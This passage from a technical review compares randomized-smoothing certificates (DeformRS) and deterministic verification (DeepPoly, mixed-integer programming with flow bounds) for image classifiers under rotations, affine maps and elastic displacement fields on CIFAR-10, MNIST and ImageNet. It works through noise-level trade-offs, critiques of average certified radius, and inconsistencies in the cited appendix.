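The stronger guarantee also takes longer to compute. In a comparison on 100 CIFAR-10 images, Alfarra and colleagues measured 12.4 seconds for certifying rotations with their method and 462 seconds with TSS. Scalings took 12.2 and 943 seconds, and translations took 8.7 and 27.2 seconds. The DCT family, the only elastic one they certified with DeformRS-Par, took 16.0 seconds, and DeformRS-VF took 9.1 seconds. They reported no TSS time for either.

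## How warp family and noise level trade radius against accuracy

Each DeformRS figure in the comparison with TSS is the best result from several networks that Alfarra and colleagues trained and certified at different noise levels. Their appendix lists the other results, for rotations, scalings, translations, affine maps, cosine fields and full displacement fields. Within one family, these tables show how much accuracy falls as the radius grows. Converting one warp into the units of several families shows how much accuracy falls when certifying a wider family.

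### More noise on every pixel

For full displacement fields, the appendix gives certified accuracy at radii from 1 to 10 pixels, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole field. A selection (in percent):

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, 1 px | 5 px | 10 px | MNIST, 1 px | 5 px | 10 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.8 | 46.9 | 0 | 95.4 | 31.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 66.8 | 51.1 | 29.3 | 79.3 | 26.2 | 0.3 |
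| 0.3 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 35.6 | 23.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 56.2 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The zeros come from the number of samples. With 100,000 samples, no certified radius can exceed about 3.81 times the noise level, which at σ = 0.1 is 6.1 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on MNIST, so even a perfect network would score 0 at 7 pixels.

On CIFAR-10, the trade-off is gradual. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers certified accuracy by 25 points at a radius of 1 pixel and raises it by 42 points at 10 pixels. The curves cross near 6 pixels, where the six noise levels from 0.2 to 0.7 all certify between 47.0% and 47.3% of the images. Among these six, weaker noise certifies more images at every smaller radius in the appendix and fewer at every larger one. On MNIST, accuracy drops sharply, to 23% at σ = 0.3 and about 11% at σ = 0.9. A network that always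 answered "1" would also get about 11%, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones.

Alfarra and colleagues noticed that some CIFAR-10 images get radii large enough to cover visible deformations. They believe the reason is colour, which helps to tell photographs apart when texture is gone. The size of the noise supports this. At σ = 0.9 each shift component has a standard deviation of 14.4 pixels on a 32-pixel image, so on average about 58% of the reading positions fall outside the picture and the rest are scattered over most of it. Little of the arrangement can survive this, but the mix of colours does, and a classifier can probably separate ships on blue water from deer on green grass by colour alone. Digits have no colour, so a classifier has to recognise them by the arrangement of their strokes, and jitter of 4 pixels is enough to break up a stroke 2 or 3 pixels wide.

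The tables for full fields and cosine fields have no column for radius zero, so the clean accuracy of these networks is unknown. It can't be lower than the accuracy in the first column, for a radius of 1 pixel. At σ = 0.9 the two are probably close, because certifying 1 pixel requires only 53% of the votes. At σ = 0.1 it requires 73%, so the 75.8% in the first column excludes every correctly classified image with a vote between 50% and 73%.

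### More noise on a few parameters

For affine maps and for cosine fields with eight coefficients, the radius is the Euclidean norm of the parameters in normalised units. These are the CIFAR-10 results in percent:

| σ | Affine, radius 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Cosine, radius 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.3 | 65.9 | 0 | 83.2 | 39.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 46.5 | 79.4 | 56.3 | 25.2 |
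| 0.3 | 88.1 | 75.7 | 50.8 | 74.5 | 57.7 | 37.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.2 | 69.5 | 45.9 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | 75.4 | 61.2 | 39.2 | 66.8 | 56.1 | 44.1 |

For affine maps, doubling the noise from σ = 0.1 to 0.2 raises certified accuracy at every listed radius. Certifying a radius of 0.1 requires 84% of the votes at σ = 0.1 but only 69% at σ = 0.2, and the stronger noise lowers the network's vote share by less than that difference. Too little noise therefore hurts even at small radii. Raising the noise beyond 0.3 lowers affine accuracy at every listed radius up to 0.6 and helps only at larger radii, where fewer than a fifth of the images have a certificate. For the cosine networks, accuracy at radius 0.5 keeps rising up to σ = 0.5, but accuracy at radius 0.1 falls by 16 points. On MNIST, accuracy at radius 0.1 falls further, from 97.6% at σ = 0.1 to 69.1% at σ = 0.5.

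The cosine results also suggest how far, in pixels, a coefficient of a given size moves the image, which the definition of the family leaves open. If every basis field had length 1, noise of σ = 0.5 would produce smooth warps that move a CIFAR-10 pixel by only about half a pixel in each direction. A network trained on such mild warps should classify well over 80% of the images correctly, yet the network at σ = 0.5 certifies only 66.8% at a radius that requires 58% of the votes. If the coefficients multiply the cosines directly, the same noise moves a pixel by about 12 pixels, which fits the loss of accuracy much better. The evidence is indirect, but it favours the direct scale or something close to it.

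Rotations are far cheaper. The noise is uniform between −λ and λ, and the last column is the average certified radius (ACR), which counts misclassified images as zero:

| λ | 0° | 10° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54° | 93.1 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.2° |
| 72° | 92.6 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 80.7 | 0 | 0 | 62.2° |
| 108° | 91.2 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 0 | 90.7° |
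| 162° | 88.1 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 132.3° |
| 180° | 43.3 | 40.0 | 33.8 | 25.6 | 18.6 | 12.7 | 36.5° |

Tripling the range from 54° to 162° lowers clean accuracy by 5 points. A failed training run is the most likely explanation for the drop at 180°, because the pictures are hardly more varied than at 162°, and on MNIST the network for 180° still classifies 94.6% of the digits correctly. Smaller irregularities appear throughout the appendix. On MNIST, for example, clean accuracy under random scaling is 98.0% for λ = 30%, 92.8% for 40% and 99.0% for 50%, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring rows may mean nothing.

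### One warp measured in several families

A 10° rotation is represented by one number in a rotation certificate, six in an affine certificate and 2,048 in a full-field certificate. The fraction of CIFAR-10 images each certificate covers for this rotation is its certified accuracy at a radius equal to the rotation's norm in that warp family.

For a rotation by $\theta$, the affine parameters have the norm

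$$\sqrt{2(\cos\theta-1)^2+2\sin^2\theta} = 2\sqrt2\,\sin(\theta/2).$$

A rotation by $\theta$ moves each pixel by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its distance from the centre. The root of the summed squared distances on a 32 × 32 grid is 418 pixels, so the field norm is $2\sin(\theta/2)\times 418$. A scaling by 20% has an affine norm of $0.2\sqrt2$ and a field norm of $0.2\times418$. A translation by $t$ pixels has an affine norm of $t/16$ and a field norm of $32t$. The last row of the table is an elastic warp, a horizontal stretch whose shifts follow a cosine from 2 pixels at one edge to −2 at the other. The warp has a flow of at most 0.2, and its cosine entry in the table assumes the direct scale.

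| Warp | Certificate for its own parameters | Affine certificate | Full-field certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 91.8% | norm 0.246: 77.1 to 85.5% | norm 73 px: 0% |
| Rotation by 30° | 88.8% | norm 0.732: 9.7 to 18.1% | norm 216 px: 0% |
| Translation by 2 px | 92.6% | norm 0.125: 85.5 to 90.5% | norm 64 px: 0% |
| Scaling by 20% | 90.5% | norm 0.283: 77.1 to 85.5% | norm 84 px: 0% |
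| Cosine stretch of 2 px | 69.5 to 83.2% | outside the family | norm 45 px: at most 28% |

Each entry uses the best noise level for its radius. Some entries are ranges because the appendix lists accuracy only at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The full-field table stops at 10 pixels, but the zeros are certain because 100,000 votes can't certify more than 55 pixels even at σ = 0.9. The 28% for the stretch is an upper bound derived from the ACR, which equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. At σ = 0.9 the ACR is 14.6 pixels, and the listed accuracies account for at least 4.6 of them. If more than 28% of the images still had a certificate at 45 pixels, they would add more area than the remaining 10 pixels.

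Alfarra and colleagues make the same comparison for the 2-pixel translation, but they give the norm of its field on an $M\times N$ image as $\sqrt{2MN}$, about 45 pixels here. Each of the 1,024 pixels contributes $2^2$ to the sum of squares, so the norm is $2\sqrt{MN} = 64$ pixels. The larger norm strengthens their point that a more general family leaves only imperceptible warps certifiable.

The differences come from the share of votes each certificate requires. The rotation network with λ = 54° needs 59% of the votes to certify a 10° rotation. The affine network with σ = 0.2 needs 89%, because most of the affine ball consists of shears, stretches and translations unrelated to the rotation. The full-field network with σ = 0.9 would need 99.99998%, and proving that would take about 33 million warped copies, all classified the same way.

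The table doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate, because Alfarra and colleagues trained each network on its own warp family. Unlike the rotation network, the affine network had to recognise sheared photographs. But the affine network with σ = 0.2 still certifies 90.5% at radius 0.1, so training on six parameters instead of one can't have reduced accuracy much. Most of the accuracy loss at 30° comes from the radius.

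On ImageNet the affine networks use much weaker noise, between 0.03 and 0.06, and their radii can't exceed 0.229. A 10° rotation has an affine norm of 0.246, so the affine certificate covers it for no ImageNet photograph, while the rotation network covers it for 39%. The affine and translation networks perform almost equally on a 5-pixel translation, which has an affine norm of only 0.045 on a 224-pixel image. The affine networks certify between 44% and 46% of photographs at that norm, and the translation networks certify between 45% and 48% at 4 to 6 pixels.

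### Why a wide family is expensive

In a warp family with $d$ parameters, Gaussian noise has a typical norm of $\sigma\sqrt d$, but the certified radius stays below $3.81\,\sigma$ for any $d$. For a translation, which has two parameters, the radius can be larger than the typical noise norm. A full displacement field on CIFAR-10 has 2048 parameters, so the typical noise norm is about $45\,\sigma$, or about 12 times the largest radius it can certify. The same imbalance occurs on MNIST.

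The roughness of the noise matters as well as the number of parameters. At σ = 0.5, both the translation network and the full-field network see every pixel shifted with a standard deviation of 8 pixels in each direction. The translation noise differs only in that it moves all pixels together. The translation network certifies 92.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2 pixels and 77.8% at 10 pixels. The full-field network certifies 56.2% at a field norm of 1 pixel, and even a unanimous vote would cover a translation of only 0.95 pixels.

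The covariance form of the certificate shows how much of this gap comes from geometry. A field $\tau$ is safe if $\sqrt{\tau^\top\Sigma^{-1}\tau}$ stays below a threshold that depends only on the votes, so a warp with a larger root is harder to certify. Suppose every shift component has standard deviation $s$ and the attacker translates an image of side $W$ sideways by $t$ pixels.

1. With independent jitter, $\Sigma = s^2I$ and the price is $\|\tau\|_2/s = tW/s$.
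2. Let $e$ be the unit vector in the direction of the translation, with the value $1/W$ at every horizontal component, so that $\tau = tW\,e$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\tau^\top\Sigma^{-1}\tau \ge t^2W^2/(e^\top\Sigma e)$ for any covariance matrix.
3. $e^\top\Sigma e$ is the sum of $W^4$ covariances divided by $W^2$. None of them exceeds $s^2$, so $e^\top\Sigma e \le W^2s^2$.
4. The price is therefore at least $t/s$, and noise that moves all pixels nearly together comes arbitrarily close to it.

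A translation can thus take up to $W$ times less of the certified radius under smooth noise than under jitter of the same strength, which is 32 times less on CIFAR-10 and 224 times less on ImageNet. Blurred noise falls between the two, with a reduction of about $2\sqrt\pi\,b$ times when the blur width $b$ is well below the image size. This gives the factor of 14 from the earlier example for $b=4$, and 3.5 for $b=1$.

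Blurring helps against smooth fields but hurts against rough ones, because the variances in all independent directions add up to $2W^2s^2$ whatever the blur. With $b=1$, shifting alternate columns left and right uses up 20 times as much of the certified radius as it does under independent jitter, and shifting pixels in a checkerboard pattern uses up more than 1,000 times as much. This trade is worthwhile for someone who cares only about elastic warps.

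Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, extend the formula to other kinds of noise and other norms. If a method certifies $\|\delta\|_p\le R$ with independent noise, then multiplying that noise by an invertible matrix $\Sigma$ gives the certificate $\|\Sigma^{-1}\delta\|_p\le R$. (They call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, but it multiplies the noise, so with Gaussian noise the covariance is $\Sigma^\top\Sigma$.) Their proof allows correlations between dimensions, but their method learns only a separate noise strength for each pixel, because a full matrix for an ImageNet image has about 23 billion entries. They suggest using matrices with a simpler structure, such as a blur, which is defined by a single number and can be inverted with a Fourier transform if it wraps around at the border. Displacement fields are therefore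 a more natural use for correlated noise than pixel values, for which nobody knows in advance which directions matter.

The usual summaries of a certificate would hide the benefit of blurring, though. Hong and colleagues derive a plain radius from the weakest noise strength in any dimension, and by the same argument the plain radius for blurred noise with $b=1$ is less than a thousandth of that for jitter. *ANCER* compares certified regions by the $n$-th root of their volume, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With equal votes, blurring always shrinks this root, because variances with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal. For $b=1$ it falls to about a seventh. Both measures give a checkerboard of shifts the same weight as a gentle stretch. An elastic certificate should instead state how far it covers a few named warps.

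### The average certified radius as a summary

Alfarra and colleagues report the ACR for every network. On CIFAR-10 the full-field network with the best ACR is the one with the most noise:

| σ | ACR | Certified accuracy at 1 px | Certified accuracy at 2 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 px | 75.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 px | 61.8% | 59.1% |
| 0.6 | 11.0 px | 54.4% | 53.1% |
| 0.9 | 14.6 px | 50.7% | 49.7% |

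The network with σ = 0.9 is also the least accurate of the nine in the appendix at every radius up to 5 pixels. Among the cosine networks, the one with σ = 0.6 likewise has the best ACR (0.47) and the lowest accuracy at radius 0.1 (62.8%).

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) explain why this happens in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proving that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the procedure takes enough samples. Raising the noise level has the same effect when the number of samples is fixed. On MNIST at σ = 0.9, a program that labels every image "1" gets a unanimous vote, and so a radius of 48 pixels, on every image. It's right for 11.35% of them, so its ACR is 5.4 pixels, while the best of the nine real networks reaches 4.0. On CIFAR-10, a constant answer would have an ACR of 5.5 pixels, higher than that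 of the network with σ = 0.1, which certifies 69.5% of the images at 2 pixels.

Easy images also dominate the average certified radius (ACR). Raising an image's vote from 99% to 99.9% lifts its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same gain as raising the vote from 0% to 76%. Sun and colleagues found that training methods that improve the ACR do so at the expense of hard images. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, plain training on noisy images gave an ACR of 0.56 and a clean accuracy of 68.7%. The best earlier method raised the ACR to 0.76, but clean accuracy fell to 62.3%. Sun and colleagues matched that ACR by changing plain training to discard hard images, show the network easy ones more often and search for difficult noise, which gave a clean accuracy of 59.3%.

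DeformRS training doesn't have this bias, because it only warps the training images at random. The bias arises when someone uses the ACR to choose a noise level or compare two families. Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. For full fields on CIFAR-10, it falls from 75.8% at 1 pixel to 51.1% at 5 pixels and 42.4% at 10. This curve shows what the method can do at a radius fixed beforehand, but no single network achieves the whole curve. The second is the distribution of the votes for the winning class. It has an added advantage for warps because vote shares have no unit, so readers could interpret a cosine family's results without knowing how its coefficients are scaled.

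### Entries that cannot be right

Some numbers in the appendix contradict the theorem or each other. With uniform noise, no certified angle can reach λ, yet the ImageNet rotation network with λ = 90° is listed with a certified accuracy of 29% at 90° and 17% at 180°. Its listed ACR of 73° is also impossible, because the network classifies 40.6% of the images correctly, which limits the ACR to 36.5°. Nor does the ACR match the certified accuracies in the same row, since the area under them is about 52°. These errors don't affect the 39% that Alfarra and colleagues report for 10° rotations on ImageNet, which comes from the network with λ = 108°.

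On CIFAR-10, the rotation network with λ = 126° has an ACR of 117.8°, above its limit of 114.2°, while the next network, with λ = 144°, has an ACR of 105.1°. These two values are probably swapped, since exchanging them makes ACR rise steadily with λ.

The main text and the appendix also give different figures for some results. For full fields on CIFAR-10 at 2 pixels, the text gives 60% and the appendix 69.5%. For cosine fields on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.2, the text gives 80%, but the best appendix entry is 69.5%. For 5-pixel translations on ImageNet, the text gives 48.2%, which is higher than the best appendix entry at 4 pixels, 47.6%, even though accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. The 48.2% may come from a noise level that the appendix omits. These differences are much smaller than the trends across noise levels and warp families, but a comparison decided by a few percentage points shouldn't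 rely on a single entry.

### A noise level for each image

On CIFAR-10, no full-field network does well at both small and large radii. With σ = 0.1, certified accuracy is 75.8% at 1 pixel and zero at 10 pixels, while with σ = 0.9 it is 50.7% and 41.8%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) describe the same problem for pixel noise and solve it by choosing a noise level for each image. They prove that the usual radius remains valid if the chosen level is constant within the certified ball, and they guarantee this by smoothing the choice too. One smoothed network, with its own strong noise, selects the noise level, and a second smoothed network classifies the image at that level. The certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Inference takes about 60% longer. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at pixel-noise radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15 to 20% higher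 in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. Some of those methods, including *ANCER*, must store the regions they have already certified, so their results can depend on the order of the queries.

Their proof limits how fast the smoothed score can change, as the proof for displacement fields does, so it should carry over to them. Against a parameter attacker, no second vote is needed. Such an attacker changes the warp but not the original picture, so a noise level that depends only on the original picture is constant over all the warps the certificate covers. The system only has to choose the level before counting the votes, for instance with a small separate batch of warped copies. If it instead certified each image at nine levels and kept the largest radius, the chance of a wrong certificate could rise from 0.001 to 0.009. An image attacker influences the choice of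 level, because the system sees only the warped picture, so the second vote is necessary. Sun and colleagues tested only pixel noise, so how much a full-field or cosine certificate would gain is unknown.

### Discarding unwanted random warps

A designer might discard random warps that fold the image or move a pixel too far, so that the network classifies only realistic images. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. If the system discards nine of ten copies and 90% of the remaining ones get label A, then only 9% of all the noise gives label A, and the smoothing theorem applies to that 9%. The share among the kept copies can change quickly as the attacker moves the centre of the noise, because the number of kept copies changes too. In a test on a published image classifier that discards low-confidence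 copies, using the kept copies' vote in the ordinary formula seemed to certify 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, while the valid calculation certified 32.0%. For 12 of 128 images, an attack found a change of label inside the claimed radius.

However, the ordinary formula remains correct for the survivors' vote if the set of accepted values is convex, meaning that the average of any two accepted values is also accepted. A limit on a warp's maximum displacement is convex, because each shift has to stay inside a disc. So is a flow bound, which limits differences between neighbouring shifts. "No folds" is not convex, because a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right are both free of folds, but their average reads every pixel from the centre of the picture. A designer who wants no folds should therefore filter by a flow bound below 1/2. The theorem assumes noise of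 equal strength in all directions, but it also applies to blurred noise, because whitening gives that noise equal strength in all directions and keeps convex sets convex.

The check must apply to the total field, which is the sum of the attacker's shifts and the random ones. If the system checks only the random part, the set of accepted total fields moves with the attacker's field, and the theorem no longer applies.

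A flow filter would reject almost every field with independent jitter, because at 1.4 pixels of noise on a digit nearly a third of horizontal neighbours change order. Smooth noise makes the filter feasible. With a blur width of 4 and shifts of 0.7 pixels, the difference between neighbouring shifts has a standard deviation of 0.12 pixels, and at most about 15% of the random fields on a digit exceed a flow of 1/2. Rejected fields take little time, since the system can check them before it runs the network.

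For filters that aren't convex, Khilji and colleagues offer a certificate that is always valid. It counts every discarded copy as a vote for no class and divides by the total number of copies, which makes the radius smaller. On 2,000 photographs similar to CIFAR-10, the method certified 725 at a radius of 0.2, compared with 948 for smoothing without a filter. That filter selected pictures by their pixel values, so the result doesn't show whether discarding implausible warps would help. A convex filter avoids this penalty, and the gain would depend on how many more votes a network gets when it is given only warps without folds.

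## Exact and relaxed verification of smooth displacement fields

Smoothing certifies a vote over many random warps, whereas Ruoss and colleagues analyse the trained network itself. For a given picture, they try to prove that the network returns the same label under every displacement field that shifts pixels by at most $\delta$ horizontally and vertically, with neighbouring shifts differing by at most the flow bound $\gamma$. They compute which brightnesses each pixel can take under such fields and pass the result to a verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. If the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout the set, no field within these limits can change the label.

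### The range of each pixel

With shifts of up to $\delta$ in each direction, a pixel reads its value from somewhere in a square of side $2\delta$ centred on itself. Within one grid cell, bilinear interpolation gives the brightness at horizontal position $v$ and vertical position $w$ as

$$A + Bv + Cw + Dvw,$$

where the four constants depend on the pixels at the cell's corners. For fixed $v$ this is linear in $w$. From any point inside the reachable part of the cell, one can therefore move up or down without lowering the brightness until one hits the edge, and move the other way without raising it. So the smallest and the largest brightness both occur on the boundary of the reachable part.

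The boundary consists of segments parallel to the axes, and brightness is linear along each of them, so only the corners need checking. For $\delta < 1$ the square overlaps four cells. The four overlaps have nine distinct corners, which are the pixel's own position and eight points around it, so nine interpolations give the exact brightness range.

Other limits on the shifts need more work. If $\delta$ limits the length of each shift, the pixel can move anywhere within a disc, and an extreme value may lie on the curved edge. Ruoss and colleagues find the candidates there from the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. They avoid Newton's method and similar searches because an approximate search doesn't guarantee valid bounds.

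For a greyscale picture without a flow bound, these ranges describe the set of warped pictures exactly. Pixels move independently and brightness varies continuously with position, so every picture whose pixels lie within their ranges comes from some field. In a colour picture, the three channels of a pixel share one shift, so the ranges also allow colours that no single shift produces. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 fields with $\delta = 1$, found that the sampled values filled 98.84% of their ranges on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the ranges are reasonably tight. But the figure was 99.10% on MNIST, where the ranges are exact, so the test mostly measures how close random sampling gets to the extremes of each channel. It can't detect combinations of channel values that no shift produces.

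### Adding the flow bound

Ranges alone treat neighbouring pixels as unrelated, so they include pictures that only a scrambled field could produce. The flow bound rules these fields out, but it restricts shifts, while the network reads brightnesses. Ruoss and colleagues connect the two with a pair of planes for each pixel. If $(v,w)$ is now the pixel's own shift, its brightness $x$ satisfies

$$\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 v + \lambda_2 w \;\le\; x \;\le\; \upsilon_0 + \upsilon_1 v + \upsilon_2 w.$$

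The lower plane is the solution of a small linear program (the minimisation of a linear expression under linear constraints). The program minimises the total gap between the plane and the brightness at the candidate points, with the constraint that the plane stays below the brightness at each of them. Checking these points is enough because subtracting a plane from $A+Bv+Cw+Dvw$ leaves an expression of the same form, which also has its minimum at a corner. The upper plane is found the same way.

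DeepG, the verifier for rotations that Alfarra and colleagues included in their comparison, already used linear bounds of this kind. For a rotation they are sufficient, since all pixels depend on the same angle and the bounds link them automatically. In a displacement field every pixel has its own shift, so the planes say nothing about how two pixels relate, and on their own they can't improve on the ranges. The improvement comes from adding, for every pair of neighbours $i$ and $j$,

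$$-\gamma \le v_i - v_j \le \gamma, \qquad -\gamma \le w_i - w_j \le \gamma.$$

On an MNIST digit this adds 6,048 inequalities.

### Two ways of bounding the network

The networks in these experiments use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input $x$ into $y = \max(0,x)$. A verifier must account for the kink at zero in every unit whose input can take either sign.

DeepPoly bounds the function at each kink with one straight line below and one above. It then rewrites the quantity of interest layer by layer until it becomes a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. Without a flow bound, it bounds this sum by inserting the smallest or largest value of each pixel. With a flow bound, it solves a linear program over all brightnesses and shifts, subject to the planes and neighbour constraints. It repeats this for each neuron it bounds, which makes the flow bound slow to compute.

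Mixed-integer linear programming represents the kink exactly. If the input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, a variable $z$ that must be 0 or 1 goes into the constraints

$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge x,\quad y \le uz,\quad y \le x - l(1-z).$$

The constraints force $y=x$ when $z=1$ and $y=0$ when $z=0$. The solver may have to search through very many combinations of zeros and ones, so Ruoss and colleagues stop it after five minutes.

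On a greyscale picture without a flow bound, both the ranges and the network are exact, so a finished run proves either that the label is safe or that some field changes it. Ruoss and colleagues show a digit at $\delta = 0.3$ for which their attack found no such field, although the solver's failure to certify the digit implied that one existed. With a flow bound, the planes make the set of inputs slightly too large, so a failed proof no longer means that some field changes the label.

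### The two-pixel example

Ruoss and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two input pixels, $x_0 = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$. These values fit an image whose rows all read 0, 0, 0.5, 1, with the two pixels in the middle. The limits are $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.25$. Moving up to half a pixel left or right lets $x_0$ range from 0 to 0.25 and $x_1$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

The network computes

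$$x_2 = 2x_0 - x_1 + 0.25,\qquad x_3 = x_1 - x_0 + 0.125,$$

applies a ReLU to each to get $x_4$ and $x_5$, and outputs the scores $x_6 = -2x_4$ and $x_7 = x_5 - x_4$. The label is right if $x_7 > x_6$.

Inserting the ranges step by step places $x_6$ between −1 and 0 and $x_7$ between −0.375 and 0.875. These overlap, so the proof fails. DeepPoly keeps the connection between the two scores:

$$x_7 - x_6 = x_4 + x_5 \ge x_3 = x_1 - x_0 + 0.125 \ge 0.25 - 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125.$$

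The middle inequality uses $x_4 \ge 0$ and $x_5 \ge x_3$. The difference is positive, so the label is safe, and the argument does not use the flow bound.

Ruoss and colleagues then change the constant in $x_3$ from 0.125 to −0.125. The same calculation now gives only $-0.125$, and certification fails. In this worst case, the left pixel takes its value from half a pixel to its right and the right pixel from half a pixel to its left, so both use the same point. Their shifts differ by a whole pixel, four times the difference the flow bound allows.

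Let $v$ and $w$ now be the horizontal shifts of the left and right pixel. The planes are $x_0 \le 0.125 + 0.25v$ and $x_1 \ge 0.5 + 0.5w$, and inserting them gives

$$x_7 - x_6 \ge 0.25 + 0.5w - 0.25v.$$

If $v$ and $w$ can take any values between −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is still $-0.125$. Rewriting the expression brings in the difference of the shifts:

$$0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w-v) \ge 0.25 - 0.125 - 0.0625 = 0.0625.$$

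The difference is positive and certification succeeds.

Without the flow bound, DeepPoly fails because its linear bounds on the ReLUs are loose. The modified network is safe for every field with $\delta = 0.5$, since a ReLU output is never below its input and so $x_4 + x_5 \ge x_2 + x_3 = x_0 + 0.125 \ge 0.125$. A mixed-integer solver would prove this without the flow bound. Here the flow bound makes up for a loose analysis, but in larger networks it can also exclude fields that would change the label.

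### Experiments

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so one percentage point is one image. They trained one small convolutional MNIST network on digits warped by an attack with $\delta = 0.5$. The other convolutional networks came from DiffAI, a method that trains a network to have provable bounds, here against changes in pixel values. These are the certification rates in percent at $\delta = 0.4$:

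| Network | Verifier | No flow bound | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, trained on warps | DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 75 | 77 |
| | Mixed-integer | 89 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST, large, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| | Mixed-integer | 84 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | DeepPoly | 31 | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| | Mixed-integer | 38 | 46 | 67 | 69 |

DeepPoly gains most on the network trained on warps. On that network, k-ReLU, a tighter verifier that considers several units together, falls in between, at 24% without a flow bound and 51% at $\gamma = 0.1$. DeepPoly gains almost nothing on the DiffAI networks, probably because DiffAI training already favours networks that loose bounds can certify.

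The largest gains occur at flow bounds that allow little elastic warping. At $\gamma = 0.001$, the shifts at opposite corners of a digit image, 54 steps apart, differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each direction, so the field is nearly a translation by less than half a pixel. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a shift can change from −0.4 to 0.4 pixels within eight pixels, which is a tiny elastic warp. The mixed-integer rate on CIFAR-10 is 46% at this bound and rises to 69% only for the near-translations.

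The rates also fall quickly as the shifts get larger. For a small DiffAI network on MNIST without a flow bound, the mixed-integer rate is 91% at $\delta = 0.3$, 50% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.9. If $\delta$ limits the length of each shift instead of its two components, the rates at 0.5 and 0.9 are 74% and 13%.

None of these percentages is a certified accuracy as the term is used for smoothing, which is the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and certified. The small CIFAR-10 network classifies 42.6% of the test images correctly, so its certified accuracy can't be 69%. If the 69% is a share of the correctly classified images, the network's certified accuracy is about 29%.

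The largest network was a CIFAR-10 residual network with 108,000 neurons, trained with a provable defence and correct on 27.7% of test images. At $\delta = 0.4$, DeepPoly certified 72% without a flow bound and 76% at $\gamma = 0.1$, and mixed-integer programming certified 87% and 89%. Average times per image rose from 77 to 394 seconds for DeepPoly and from 446 to 1,168 seconds for mixed-integer programming. (The time limit, ten minutes for this network, applies to each mixed-integer problem, so the total for an image can exceed it.)

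On the small CIFAR-10 network, adding the flow bound at $\gamma = 0.001$ increased DeepPoly's running time from 0.2 to 93 seconds per image. Mixed-integer programming went from 59 to 294 seconds.

Ruoss and colleagues give no ImageNet results because normally trained ImageNet networks aren't provably robust, and adversarially trained ones have very low accuracy with or without a certificate. Image size is a lesser obstacle. For an ImageNet photograph, computing the ranges takes at most 0.02 seconds and computing the planes takes 236 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the planes of a digit and 5 for those of a CIFAR-10 image.

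### Comparison with smoothing

The certificate of Ruoss and colleagues covers an image attacker, who submits a finished warped picture. It shows that the network gives the original and every warped version within the limits the same label. There is no second warp, so the residue that complicates smoothing doesn't arise. But the proof starts from the original, so the result is a robustness rate on test images whose originals are available, as with the sampling method of Li and colleagues for rotations.

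A deterministic proof applies to the network as trained, which classifies a picture in one pass, whereas smoothing certifies a different classifier that needs a vote for every prediction. However, the proof succeeds only if the network is trained to suit the verifier, and that training lowers accuracy a lot. The CIFAR-10 networks of Ruoss and colleagues classify 28% to 44% of the test images correctly, while the smoothed full-field classifier with the least noise classifies at least 75.8% correctly.

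**Certainty.** A completed verification holds for every field within the limits. A smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. For most uses, this difference matters less than the other three.

Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so certifying an image takes a fixed number of passes through the network, whatever its architecture. Verification time instead depends on how many neurons have an uncertain sign, and it reached almost 20 minutes per image on the 108,000-neuron network.

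The two methods also certify sets of fields with different shapes. On a 32 × 32 image, a limit of 0.4 pixels on each of the 2,048 shift components allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to $0.4\sqrt{2048} \approx 18$ pixels. The flow bound doesn't lower this maximum, because translating the image by 0.4 pixels in both directions reaches it with flow 0. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 2 pixels covers a sideways translation of only 0.06 pixels. It would need a radius of 18 pixels to include every field in the set of Ruoss and colleagues, and even at 10 pixels the best smoothed network certifies only 42% of the images. But the 2-pixel certificate does cover moving a single pixel by 2 pixels, which the limit of 0.4 excludes. For images that the network classifies correctly, the deterministic certificate is much stronger against slight warps of the whole picture.

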